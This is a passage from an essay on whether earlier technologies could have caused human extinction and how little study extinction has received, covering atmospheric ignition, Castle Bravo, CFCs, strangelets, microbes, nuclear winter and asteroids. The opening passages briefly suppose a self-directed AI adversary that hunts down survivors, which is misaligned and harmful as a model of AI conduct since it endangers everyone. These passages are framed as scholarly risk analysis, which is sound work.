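Defenders of the absence-of-threat explanation can fairly reply that self-direction can also affect whether anyone survives. A nuclear arsenal can't track down survivors on its own. Once the missiles are gone and the sky has cleared, a community in New Zealand or on a remote island is safe from that war. A self-directed adversary that wanted everyone dead, or had a goal that required it, could search for the survivors and adapt to whatever had kept them alive.

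Suppose a community has a 10 percent chance of dying out in the first year after a nuclear war, and the danger halves every year as the sky clears. Its chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81 percent. Now suppose an adversary keeps the danger at 10 percent a year. The chance of lasting 50 years is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. The first year is equally dangerous in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from persistence. (The numbers are again invented.)

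People could also hunt survivors, but a group that killed everyone else would still have to kill itself, and very few groups have wanted to do that. A machine would not have this reason to stop. But Maas and colleagues considered swarms of autonomous weapons that select and kill people without human control, and concluded that they were unlikely to cause even a global catastrophe, defined as at least a million deaths, in the near term. Making enough of them would cost too much compared with existing weapons of mass destruction. On that assessment, the swarms are less dangerous than those existing weapons, even though they can choose their victims. The argument that a machine could hunt survivors therefore applies only to a self-directed adversary that also has the means to reach people almost everywhere for a long time. This is close to what Critch and Krueger meant by prepotent technology.

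### People also decide to build AI

Another objection is that AI also depends on human decisions. People choose to build a system, train it, connect it to the internet and leave it running. If "without human agency" means that no human decision led to the outcome, then neither AI nor nuclear weapons would qualify, and only natural events such as asteroid impacts would.

If only decisions made after people put a technology into use count, an advanced AI system might need none, but neither would Kahn's Doomsday Machine, which would go off automatically after five nuclear explosions. To distinguish AI from every earlier technology, the definition must also require self-direction, which makes the claim that AI is different close to a truism.

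Nuclear weapons still differ from most other technologies in an important way, because everyone who handles them knows what they are for. A president who orders a nuclear strike knows that it will kill enormous numbers of people, which is a strong reason to hesitate. Reluctance to kill is a weak safeguard when nobody involved thinks that killing is at stake. An engineer who releases an AI system may expect it to do routine tasks such as answering emails, and someone who accidentally releases an industrial chemical or a laboratory microbe may have no warning that it could kill people.

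## Earlier technologies that might have caused extinction by accident

An accident in one place can kill everyone only if it starts a process that keeps itself going. A fire spreads because burning fuel heats the fuel beside it, a catalyst can destroy one molecule after another without getting used up, and a microbe makes more microbes. People have suspected that older technologies could start each of these processes.

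### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. If it made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, spreading the reaction across the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe recalls working on the problem while Oppenheimer was away. Bethe found such a chain reaction "incredibly unlikely", and thought Teller was soon convinced.

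Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument at length in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain, it compares two rates:

safety factor = rate at which hot air loses energy / rate at which fusion supplies it

If the factor is above 1 at every temperature, the air always cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the fire goes out.

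The energy comes from the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, which releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), mostly as the motion of fast fragments. These fragments hit other nuclei and keep them hot. But the nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes and doesn't help sustain the reaction.

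Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst case, in which nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough and every fusion releases the full 17.7 MeV. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor was enormous in moderately hot air but fell to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees.

The margin of safety appears to have been wider than a factor of 1.6. Wiescher and Langanke say that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. The fragments travel about 57 metres before they give up their energy, so a fire could start only in a ball of air with a radius of at least 57 metres. Simple arithmetic shows that heating just the nuclei in such a ball to 100 billion degrees would take some 20,000 megatons, about as much as Schell counted in all the world's arsenals in 1982. The Trinity test of July 1945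 released about 20 kilotons, a millionth of that.

LA-602 qualified its conclusion on the last page, which allowed for a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way and called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that the nuclei fused less often than LA-602 had assumed, so the true safety margin was wider. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that no explosion could make the Earth's air or oceans burn. The oceans would need about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain, and even then it would take a bomb of 20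 million megatons to ignite them.

Extinction by this route was therefore impossible, but whether people could rule it out at the time depended on who they were and when. In the summer of 1942, the few people who understood the question considered it open. By 1945 Bethe was certain it could not happen, but others were less sure. James Conant, the president of Harvard, saw the flash at Trinity last longer than he expected and briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted that he was no expert on nuclei, worried that an underwater test might make the sea explode. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the German armaments minister Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely, and got no clear answer.

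The people who assessed the danger seem to have got it right, but they were also building the bomb, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from checking their work.

### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article based on an interview with Compton. According to her, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was more than three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is a ninth of that.)

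Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, can't see how anyone could have calculated such a number. LA-602 contains no probability of disaster and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus quotes Bethe as saying, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

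Kent still thinks Compton probably said it. As far as Kent knows, Compton never publicly corrected the article, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's lives. The account in Nautilus is more skeptical, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. But in the memoir, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed that nobody should make the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea, so a low enough chance would not have satisfied them.

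The figure is poor evidence about the risk, but it may reflect what Compton thought acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

### What Castle Bravo got wrong

Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The designers had expected only the lighter of the two forms of lithium in the fuel to react, but fast neutrons also broke up the heavier one, which produced extra fuel for fusion.

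The error was a factor of more than two, larger than the 1.6 in LA-602. But 6 megatons was a best guess, whereas the 1.6 was what remained after a series of deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so the error doesn't show that the physicists of 1945 were simply lucky. The official history, *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (2013), shows that the difference between a best guess and a worst case mattered at Bikini too. The test's scientific staff had asked the designers for a maximum as well as a best estimate. About two weeks before the explosion, the designers replied that the bomb might conceivably reach 15 megatons, a maximum that held. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had based the distances for aircraft on his own, even higher limit.

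The fallout forecast was worse. At midnight before the test, officers considered a pessimistic forecast in which the wind blew towards the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik, but they wrongly decided that the fallout would not get that far. The *Legend and Lore* history argues that it would have reached the atolls even at the predicted yield, because the cloud would still have been huge. Americans at the weather station on Rongerik received an estimated 20 times the task force's maximum permissible dose, and the islanders of Rongelap were also exposed.

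The radiation monitor on Rongerik went off its scale that afternoon, but the commanders suspected that the monitor was faulty because a survey aircraft had reported clean air nearby. Several days later they learned that the aircraft had never flown near Rongerik.

Castle Bravo shows two ways a reassuring calculation can be wrong. The designers left out a reaction that turned out to matter, the kind of gap LA-602 acknowledged on its last page. The officers had plenty of correct information about the wind but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Competent people who were trying to be careful made both mistakes, though neither mistake brought extinction any closer.

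### Refrigerators and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a safe coolant for refrigerators, but for more than 40 years nobody checked whether they could cause global harm. They are nonflammable and nontoxic, and hardly anything in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. The chemist James Lovelock and his colleagues found CFCs in the air all over the Atlantic, and wrote in 1973 that the chemicals posed no conceivable hazard.

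In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases go. They drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it is removed from the stratosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons.

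The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his 1995 Nobel lecture that ozone depletion could have been much worse and that mankind had been extremely lucky. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in compounds that don't destroy ozone. Bromine escapes from such compounds much more easily, so each atom of it destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as an atom of chlorine. Industry could have used bromine compounds in its refrigerators. If it had, Crutzen thought, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

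In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065, and people in cities such as Washington would get sunburnt in about five minutes. Skin cancer and blindness would be common, and many crops would suffer. Schell feared that losing the ozone layer could cause the rest of nature to collapse, and nobody can entirely exclude that if much more ozone were lost.

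Still, extinction never seems to have been plausible. Ultraviolet light does not get through a roof, and thick clothing stops most of it. People could have grown the hardier crops, or put crops under glass that filters the worst of the light. A chlorine atom destroys ozone but, unlike a fire or a microbe, does not make more of itself, so the damage grows only while factories keep producing the gas. Once they stop, the gas clears over decades, which is slower than soot. In Crutzen's bromine world, people would have had less time to find the cause, but widespread sunburn would have given them a strong reason to look for it.

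CFCs are consistent with the absence-of-threat explanation if it concerns extinction alone. They are harder to reconcile with the belief that scientists would have noticed a deadly technology. For more than 40 years nobody had worked out what CFCs did, so informed people did not think they were dangerous, even though nobody had shown they were harmless.

### Particle colliders

In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet". Ordinary nuclei consist of two types of quark, and a strangelet would also contain a third. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might attract and absorb one ordinary nucleus after another, growing until it had consumed the Earth.

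Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that no such object exists. For extra assurance, two groups looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and the Moon is still there. Wit Busza and three colleagues used this to work out how large the risk could be. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz did the same with exploding stars, since strangelets would destroy stars too and astronomers would see more explosions. The results depended on what they assumed about how strangelets form and move. Kent's main objection is easiest to see if each limit is multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive:

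| Limit on the risk over ten years of running | Chance of catastrophe no higher than | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Busza's group, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Busza's group, more cautious | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza's group, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar's group, fast destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Dar's group, slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

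Dar's group called their main result "safe and stringent". Kent replied that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. De Rújula thought it absurd to multiply the probability by the world's population.

These numbers are upper limits, so the real risk could be anything below them. Kent himself says it is exactly zero if current theory is right. The expected deaths in the table therefore show how much reassurance the natural evidence gives without the theory, and are not predictions. The first draft by Busza's group said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The group later said that it relied on the theory, but Kent understood that officials had authorised the collider partly on the strength of the first draft.

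He also caught a plain mistake in the claim by Dar's group that their limit made it safe to run the machine for 500 million years. A risk of 1 in 50 million every ten years adds up to a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

Kent then asks how low the risk would have to be. British rules on radioactive waste treated a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people as the most that was acceptable without further efforts to reduce it. Scaled up to 6 billion people, the same standard gives

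(5 × 10⁻⁶) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

or one in a thousand trillion. If humanity would otherwise last another billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives, and the limit drops to 10⁻²² per year.

It is hard to see how any argument could meet such a standard, because the chance of a flaw in the analysis would be far greater than 10⁻²². Kent anticipates the complaint that his criteria are utopian, and replies that the collider's staff could have lowered the limits on the risk a great deal with more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments. That is fair, but the limits would still have fallen short of his standard. He also proposes agreeing on an acceptable risk before anyone wants to run a particular experiment, and having people with no stake in the experiment check its safety. These practical proposals are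 more convincing than his thresholds.

The collider started up in 2000 and ran for about 25 years. Almost every physicist would say that the danger was never real. Nobody could rule it out entirely, but only because nobody could prove that a known theory was complete.

### Engineered microbes

Biology differs from the other cases because its processes are known to sustain themselves. Diseases spread from person to person without anyone's help, but it is uncertain whether one could reach and kill everybody.

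In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one organism to another. One planned experiment would have put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Some colleagues were alarmed, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that might be more dangerous. For some experiments they called for bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. They recommended postponing the most dangerous experiments.

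The participants feared new cancers and infections that antibiotics could not cure. Extinction was hardly a concern, although in 1975 nobody could have put a firm limit on what might escape. Years of experiments then showed that the early work was much safer than many had feared, and governments relaxed the rules. As before, most of the people who checked the risks wanted to do the research, but this time reporters were present.

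Biological weapons were not on the agenda at Asilomar. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons came into force a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the outbreak ended there. Soviet scientists also worked on smallpox, which is contagious.

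In 1977 an influenza strain that had vanished about 20 years earlier reappeared and spread around the world. It was so similar to the old strain that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, a human error has already infected people on every inhabited continent, though the strain was mild by the standards of influenza.

To cause extinction, a disease would have to kill nearly everyone it infected and also reach islands, ships and remote villages with little outside contact. These requirements are hard to meet together, because dying people don't travel far and survivors quickly learn to avoid strangers. A disease that spread for a long time without symptoms before killing would partly avoid this problem. Disease seems to have contributed to fewer than 4 percent of known species extinctions since 1500. No publicly known biological weapon came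 close to meeting both requirements. But outsiders know only part of what the Soviet programme did, so extinction by an escaped weapon is the hardest case on this list to call "impossible in fact", and "very unlikely" is a safer description.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same form for the same purpose. Their proteins, for example, are left-handed. A mirror bacterium's molecules would all be reversed. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by shape, as do the viruses and enzymes that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so a mirror bacterium might grow almost unopposed in people, animals, plants and soil. The group, which included researchers who had worked towards making mirror cells, asked that nobody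 build one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. They thought building one would take at least another decade.

If this is right, mirror bacteria would meet the hardest requirement for causing extinction, because they could reach the last survivors without people carrying them. They could live in the soil and kill crops as well as people. They could do this without anyone intending it or being able to stop it, which would disprove the idea that only a machine with goals could kill everyone who was left. However, they don't show that a past technology could have caused extinction, since nobody could have made them before advanced AI and nobody can make them today.

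### What survival proves

Humanity's survival is weak evidence that these dangers were small, because only survivors can look back. The same selection effect weakens the evidence from failed predictions of extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call the resulting gap in the record the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name.

Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth, and each had a 50 percent chance of being struck by a certain kind of disaster in its past. The disaster kills everyone nine times out of ten.

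- On 500 planets it never struck, and people are alive.
- On 450 it struck and killed everyone.
- On 50 it struck and people survived.

That leaves 550 planets with historians, and only 50 of them, or 9 percent, have a record of the disaster. If the historians treat this as the true frequency, they will underestimate it by a factor of more than five. The underestimate would be larger for a more lethal disaster, and if the disaster always killed everyone, no historian would find a record of it.

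The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He denies that people who estimate risks from their own history suffer from anything like survivorship bias, the error made, for example, by judging investment funds only by those still in business. The case against the shadow is clearer if we compare two theories instead of counting historians. Suppose the disaster had a 50 percent chance of happening under the dangerous theory, as before, and a 10 percent chance under the safe theory. You initially consider the two theories equally likely, then look at your planet's history and find no disaster.

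Out of 1,000 planets, 500 would have a clean record if the dangerous theory were true, and 900 if the safe one were. A clean record therefore lowers the probability of the dangerous theory from 50 percent to 500/1,400, or about 36 percent. The reduction is the same whether the disaster would kill everyone or nobody, because a planet it never struck has a clean record in both cases.

The anthropic shadow comes back if you leave out the planets where everyone died. Of the remaining planets, 91 percent (500 of 550) have clean records under the dangerous theory and 99 percent (900 of 910) under the safe one. The probability of the dangerous theory drops only to 48 percent, so you have learned almost nothing from the record. The dispute is therefore about whether you can count your own survival as evidence or must take it for granted before you start.

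Our survival does seem to be evidence that the risk was low. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad, hears the volley, and finds himself alive. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Defenders of the "anthropic shadow", the idea that observers can't learn the risk from their own survival, can reply that a large enough universe will contain survivors somewhere whether the risk was high or low, so the existence of survivors isn't evidence for either. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory should be favored for predicting more survivors, and they aren't close to settling it.

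Some evidence avoids this problem. If strangelets had made stars in other galaxies explode, people on Earth would still be here to count the explosions, so the argument of Dar's group does not depend on human survival as much as an argument from the Earth's own age would. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's late formation to avoid the same problem. If something destroyed planets often, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them. Since the Earth formed rather late, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such events hit a given planet less than about once in a billion years.

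Even if Thomas is right, our survival is much stronger evidence about some technologies than about others. Whether a bomb can ignite the atmosphere depends on physics that doesn't change between tests, so one test that fails to ignite it is strong evidence about all bombs of that size. The Soviet test of 50 megatons in 1961 extended the evidence to far larger bombs. Laboratory accidents depend more on chance, and the risk recurs every year. If research on dangerous microbes had carried a 1 percent chance of global catastrophe every year since Asilomar, the chance of avoiding one for the first 50 years would have been 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. We can rule out a risk of 10 percent a year, because the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would then have been only 0.5 percent, but we can't confidently distinguish a risk of 1 percent from zero.

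Accidents that fell well short of killing everyone are more useful as evidence, because people survive to observe them whichever theory is true. Examples include Castle Bravo, Sverdlovsk and probably the 1977 influenza outbreak. We can learn little from them about how often an accident would lead to extinction, but they give a fair idea of how often careful people misjudge what they are handling.

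## How much extinction has been studied, and whether study rose with the threat

The best-known measure of the neglect is a bar chart comparing the number of academic papers on different topics. In August 2012 Bostrom searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for "dung beetle", "snowboarding", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction", and found the fewest papers for human extinction. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter critical of Bostrom, gives the totals as 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

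The chart is only a rough measure. Almost every paper on dung beetles contains the words "dung beetle", but a physicist who calculates whether a bomb could ignite the oceans doesn't need to write "human extinction". Still, the gap is so wide that the two subjects would be equally well studied only if a search for "human extinction" missed about 17 of every 18 relevant papers.

A recount on Google Scholar in February 2019, limited to work since 2018, narrowed the gap. It gave 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction". Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second number to 940, and adding natural hazards such as supervolcanoes raised it to 1,180. Leaving out entries that Google Scholar lists only because other works cite them cut the dung beetle count to 1,080, which put extinction slightly ahead. But while the dung beetle papers were on topic,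 many of the extinction results had nothing to do with the survival of humanity, such as astrophysics papers that happened to mention gamma-ray bursts.

The comparison with dung beetles supports the claim that there is little research on human extinction, but it doesn't show that there is too little. Dung beetles bury manure and fertilise pasture, so farmers and ecologists have good reasons to study them.

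### Counting the field

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made a more careful count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts, and found 3,437 documents. They then grouped the documents by shared references, since papers that cite the same works are probably about the same subject. They dropped stray papers and groups on other subjects, such as the existential risk an illness poses to a patient. That left 1,105 documents, about a third of the total, in ten groups.

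By one count, the literature grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or about 23 percent a year. Science as a whole grew by only a few percent a year. The yearly figures still include some irrelevant papers and some that mention the subject only in passing.

Other databases give smaller totals. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, found 455 documents on Scopus for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" up to 2024. On Web of Science, they found 244 and 76. Jehn's total is probably higher mainly because the search covered full texts. The field is small by any of these counts. By comparison, a 1999 study cited in *A large-scale bibliometric analysis of global climate change research* (2021) already drew on 2,465 climate publications.

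These searches miss a lot of relevant work. Sundaram and Mani point out that much of it appears in reports, online forums and shared Google Docs, which academic databases don't cover well. Jehn's team didn't search for "human extinction", so their results would leave out a paper on extinction that uses neither of their two phrases. The phrases also bring in irrelevant papers, since people write about "existential risks" to newspapers and shopping centres.

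A bigger problem in judging whether research followed the threat is that the phrases are recent. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002, and "global catastrophic risk" caught on only after 2008. A graph of how often academics used them would be almost flat before 2002 even if human extinction had been widely studied. The best available evidence for the earlier decades is the history of each threat.

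### Research under other names

One could object that all these counts miss people who study extinction under other names, such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. Bostrom partly concedes this in a footnote to his chart, saying that a great deal of academic literature deals with individual risks. He calls scholarly treatments of extinction or existential risk as such "rare" and gives four examples, the earliest from 1996.

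How far the objection succeeds depends on what those other researchers study. The chance that a hazard ends humanity is roughly

chance that it happens × chance that it kills almost everyone × chance that the survivors die out

Existing disciplines mostly work on the first factor and the physical side of the second. *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold* (Baum, 2018) surveys research on asteroids, probably the best understood global catastrophic risk. Researchers acknowledge that the effects on people are very uncertain, but they concentrate on the physics and the environment. Some studies leave out possibilities such as a government mistaking an exploding asteroid for a nuclear attack. If researchers know this little about how people would fare after an asteroid impact, they are unlikely to know more about a nuclear war or a pandemic.

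This may not matter much for asteroids. If astronomers find every large asteroid and show that none will hit Earth, the first factor is close to zero, and nobody needs to know how the last survivors would cope. No comparable search can rule out a nuclear war, so the objection is fairly strong for asteroids but weak for nuclear weapons, where the third factor matters and hardly anyone has studied it.

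### Nuclear weapons

The American nuclear stockpile peaked in 1967, so if research followed the number of warheads, it should have grown in the 1960s. Scientists did study fallout in the 1950s and 1960s, and RAND assessed the environmental effects of nuclear war in 1966, but the RAND study was classified, according to *Nuclear Winter Theory*, a historical review. The US National Academy of Sciences came closer to the question of extinction in 1975, when it judged that the human species would probably survive a war of 10,000 megatons, but nobody had yet thought seriously about the smoke from the fires.

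Paul Crutzen and John Birks did so in 1982. The following year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the paper that gave nuclear winter its name. It estimated that a war of 5,000 megatons would cool the land to about −20°C within a month. In the same issue of *Science*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 colleagues wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

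Research then grew quickly. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviewed the scientific and policy literature and found that publications peaked soon after 1983. Over about eight years, more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia carried out 11 comprehensive studies. The money came largely from governments, including the American agency responsible for research on the effects of nuclear weapons. Congress held hearings and ordered the Defense Department to report on the subject.

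So a technology older than AI did prompt a burst of research into whether it could devastate the whole planet, which counts somewhat against the absence-of-threat explanation. However, the burst was small and mostly about temperature and rainfall. Ehrlich's remark about extinction did not lead to a body of work on whether anyone would survive.

Science and politics also affected the timing. Several of the 1983 authors had been modelling the dust from the asteroid that was thought to have killed the dinosaurs, and could apply the same methods to smoke. Fear of nuclear war was high in the early 1980s, which could discourage research as well as encourage it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, the director of the NASA centre where three of the authors worked feared antagonising the Reagan administration, and Sagan had to talk him out of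 his objections.

By 1987 the literature was down to one or two publications a year, and from 1994 to 2006 there was almost nothing. Scouras and colleagues consider four reasons why governments lost interest:

- The Cold War ended, and a large nuclear war came to seem very unlikely.
- Nobody could agree on what to do about nuclear winter, because the obvious remedy was to get rid of most of the weapons, which many officials thought dangerous.
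- The science remained uncertain, and nobody could test it safely.
- Critics saw Sagan and others as campaigners against nuclear weapons and dismissed their results.

They think the end of the Cold War mattered most. If so, research followed the threat, or at least people's sense of it. The United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads each in 2000, and later modelling found that these could still cause a nuclear winter, but people thought a war was less likely. Scouras and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why governments stayed uninterested when relations between the nuclear powers got worse again.

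Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, with better climate models and new concern about a war between India and Pakistan. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) report in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* that they could not get money for it from the American departments of energy, defence or homeland security. The National Science Foundation and NASA didn't want to consider proposals on the subject. The team continued by using grants for related work, such as research on volcanic eruptions.

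In 2017 a programme manager at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, called Alan Robock for his opinion of a project on deliberately altering the climate. Robock asked whether the foundation might pay for research on nuclear winter. It funded the research for three years and then for three more, and by mid-2023 the money had led to 18 journal articles.

That phone call changed nothing about nuclear weapons. The United States and North Korea did exchange nuclear threats in 2017, but Robock and his colleagues had wanted to do this research for years. The researchers, the computer models and the danger were already there, but the researchers lacked money. This counts against the absence-of-threat explanation.

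Some governments still seem reluctant to learn more about the effects of nuclear war. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024), the United Nations had not studied these effects since the 1980s. When Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new scientific panel to study them, 144 countries voted for it in committee. Russia, Britain and France, all nuclear-armed, cast the only votes against, and the United States abstained.

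### Asteroids

Asteroids are a cleaner test, because the danger from them has hardly changed during human history. Any increase in study must therefore have come from a change in what scientists knew, believed or could afford.

*History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) is an account by an astronomer who took part in much of that history. In 1932 astronomers found the first asteroid known to cross Earth's orbit. Fletcher Watson of Harvard described in 1941 what would happen if one a few miles wide hit Earth, and other scientists made similar points in 1949 and 1957, but their warnings had little effect. In the late 1960s a class of engineering students at MIT worked out how to stop an approaching asteroid, but their work also had little effect.

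In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues published evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. The next year NASA held a workshop on the present danger from impacts. Its members drafted a 90-page report, but the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much and never finished it. By 1988 many scientists accepted that an impact had caused one mass extinction. Yet the organisers of a conference on the subject that year at first rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison on whether it could happen again, and gave them space for a poster only after they appealed.

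By 1990 Congress was keener than NASA to address the asteroid danger. At Congress's request, a NASA committee proposed in 1992 to build six telescopes for $50 million and run them for about $10 million a year. Over 25 years they would find 90 percent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide whose orbits cross Earth's. NASA printed very few copies of the report. The official in charge thought the work competed with the basic science he preferred, and existing searches got less than $500,000 of the $1.5 million they had been promised. The effort also suffered from what Chapman calls the "giggle factor", people's tendency to laugh at the subject, and from the eagerness of some weapons scientists, who had just lost the Soviet Union as an enemy, to try out nuclear bombs on asteroids.

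In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left dark marks as big as the Earth, visible through a small telescope. Congress asked for a new search plan before the last fragment had hit. The plan, delivered in 1995, would have cost $60 million over ten years, and NASA recommended against it because money was short. NASA did not commit to finding 90 percent of the kilometre-wide asteroids until 1998, the year of a false alarm about an impact and two blockbuster films about the end of the world. It was then spending less than $2 million a year on the search.

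Large budgets came only after most of the danger of extinction from asteroids had gone. NASA announced in 2011 that astronomers had found more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. In 2005 Congress had told the agency to look for asteroids as small as 140 metres, but gave it no money for the search. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, reports that spending then grew more than fortyfold in ten years.

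A 140-metre asteroid could devastate a region but not wipe out humanity. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that astronomers had found about 45 percent of asteroids that size by April 2025, half the share the law had required by 2020. NASA is building a $1.6 billion space telescope to find more. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Congress has kept the telescope's funding and that astronomers already track the largest asteroids relatively well. Even so, the inspector general found that only one full-time civil servant ran NASA's planetary defence office, with one contractor to help.

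Once most of the big asteroids have been found, it is sensible to spend more on small ones, which hit far more often. But a larger budget for "planetary defence" then doesn't mean more spending on preventing extinction. Bostrom worried in 2013 that new money for existential risk would go mainly to minor dangers that established disciplines could study by familiar methods. Something similar happened with asteroids, though that money was never earmarked for existential risk.

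### The hottest futures

Climate change has plenty of researchers, data and funding, so a lack of these cannot explain any neglect of its worst outcomes. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that those outcomes are dangerously neglected. They wanted scientists to investigate whether warming could lead to the collapse of societies or even to human extinction, and asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for a special report on catastrophic outcomes.

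Part of their evidence came from Florian Jehn, who also led the study of the field's size. He and his colleagues had counted how often IPCC reports mention different amounts of warming, then compared the counts with how likely each amount was. The reports mentioned 1.5°C and 2°C far more often than their likelihood justified, and 3°C or more much less often.

This is decent evidence of a gap, but governments had a reason for it. In 2015 they agreed to try to keep warming within those lower limits, and then asked the IPCC what 1.5°C of warming would mean. Mentions of a temperature are also an imperfect guide to what scientists study. A great many papers on the effects of climate change have used a very-high-emissions scenario with more than 4°C of warming by 2100, and other scientists have criticised them for treating such an extreme future as normal.

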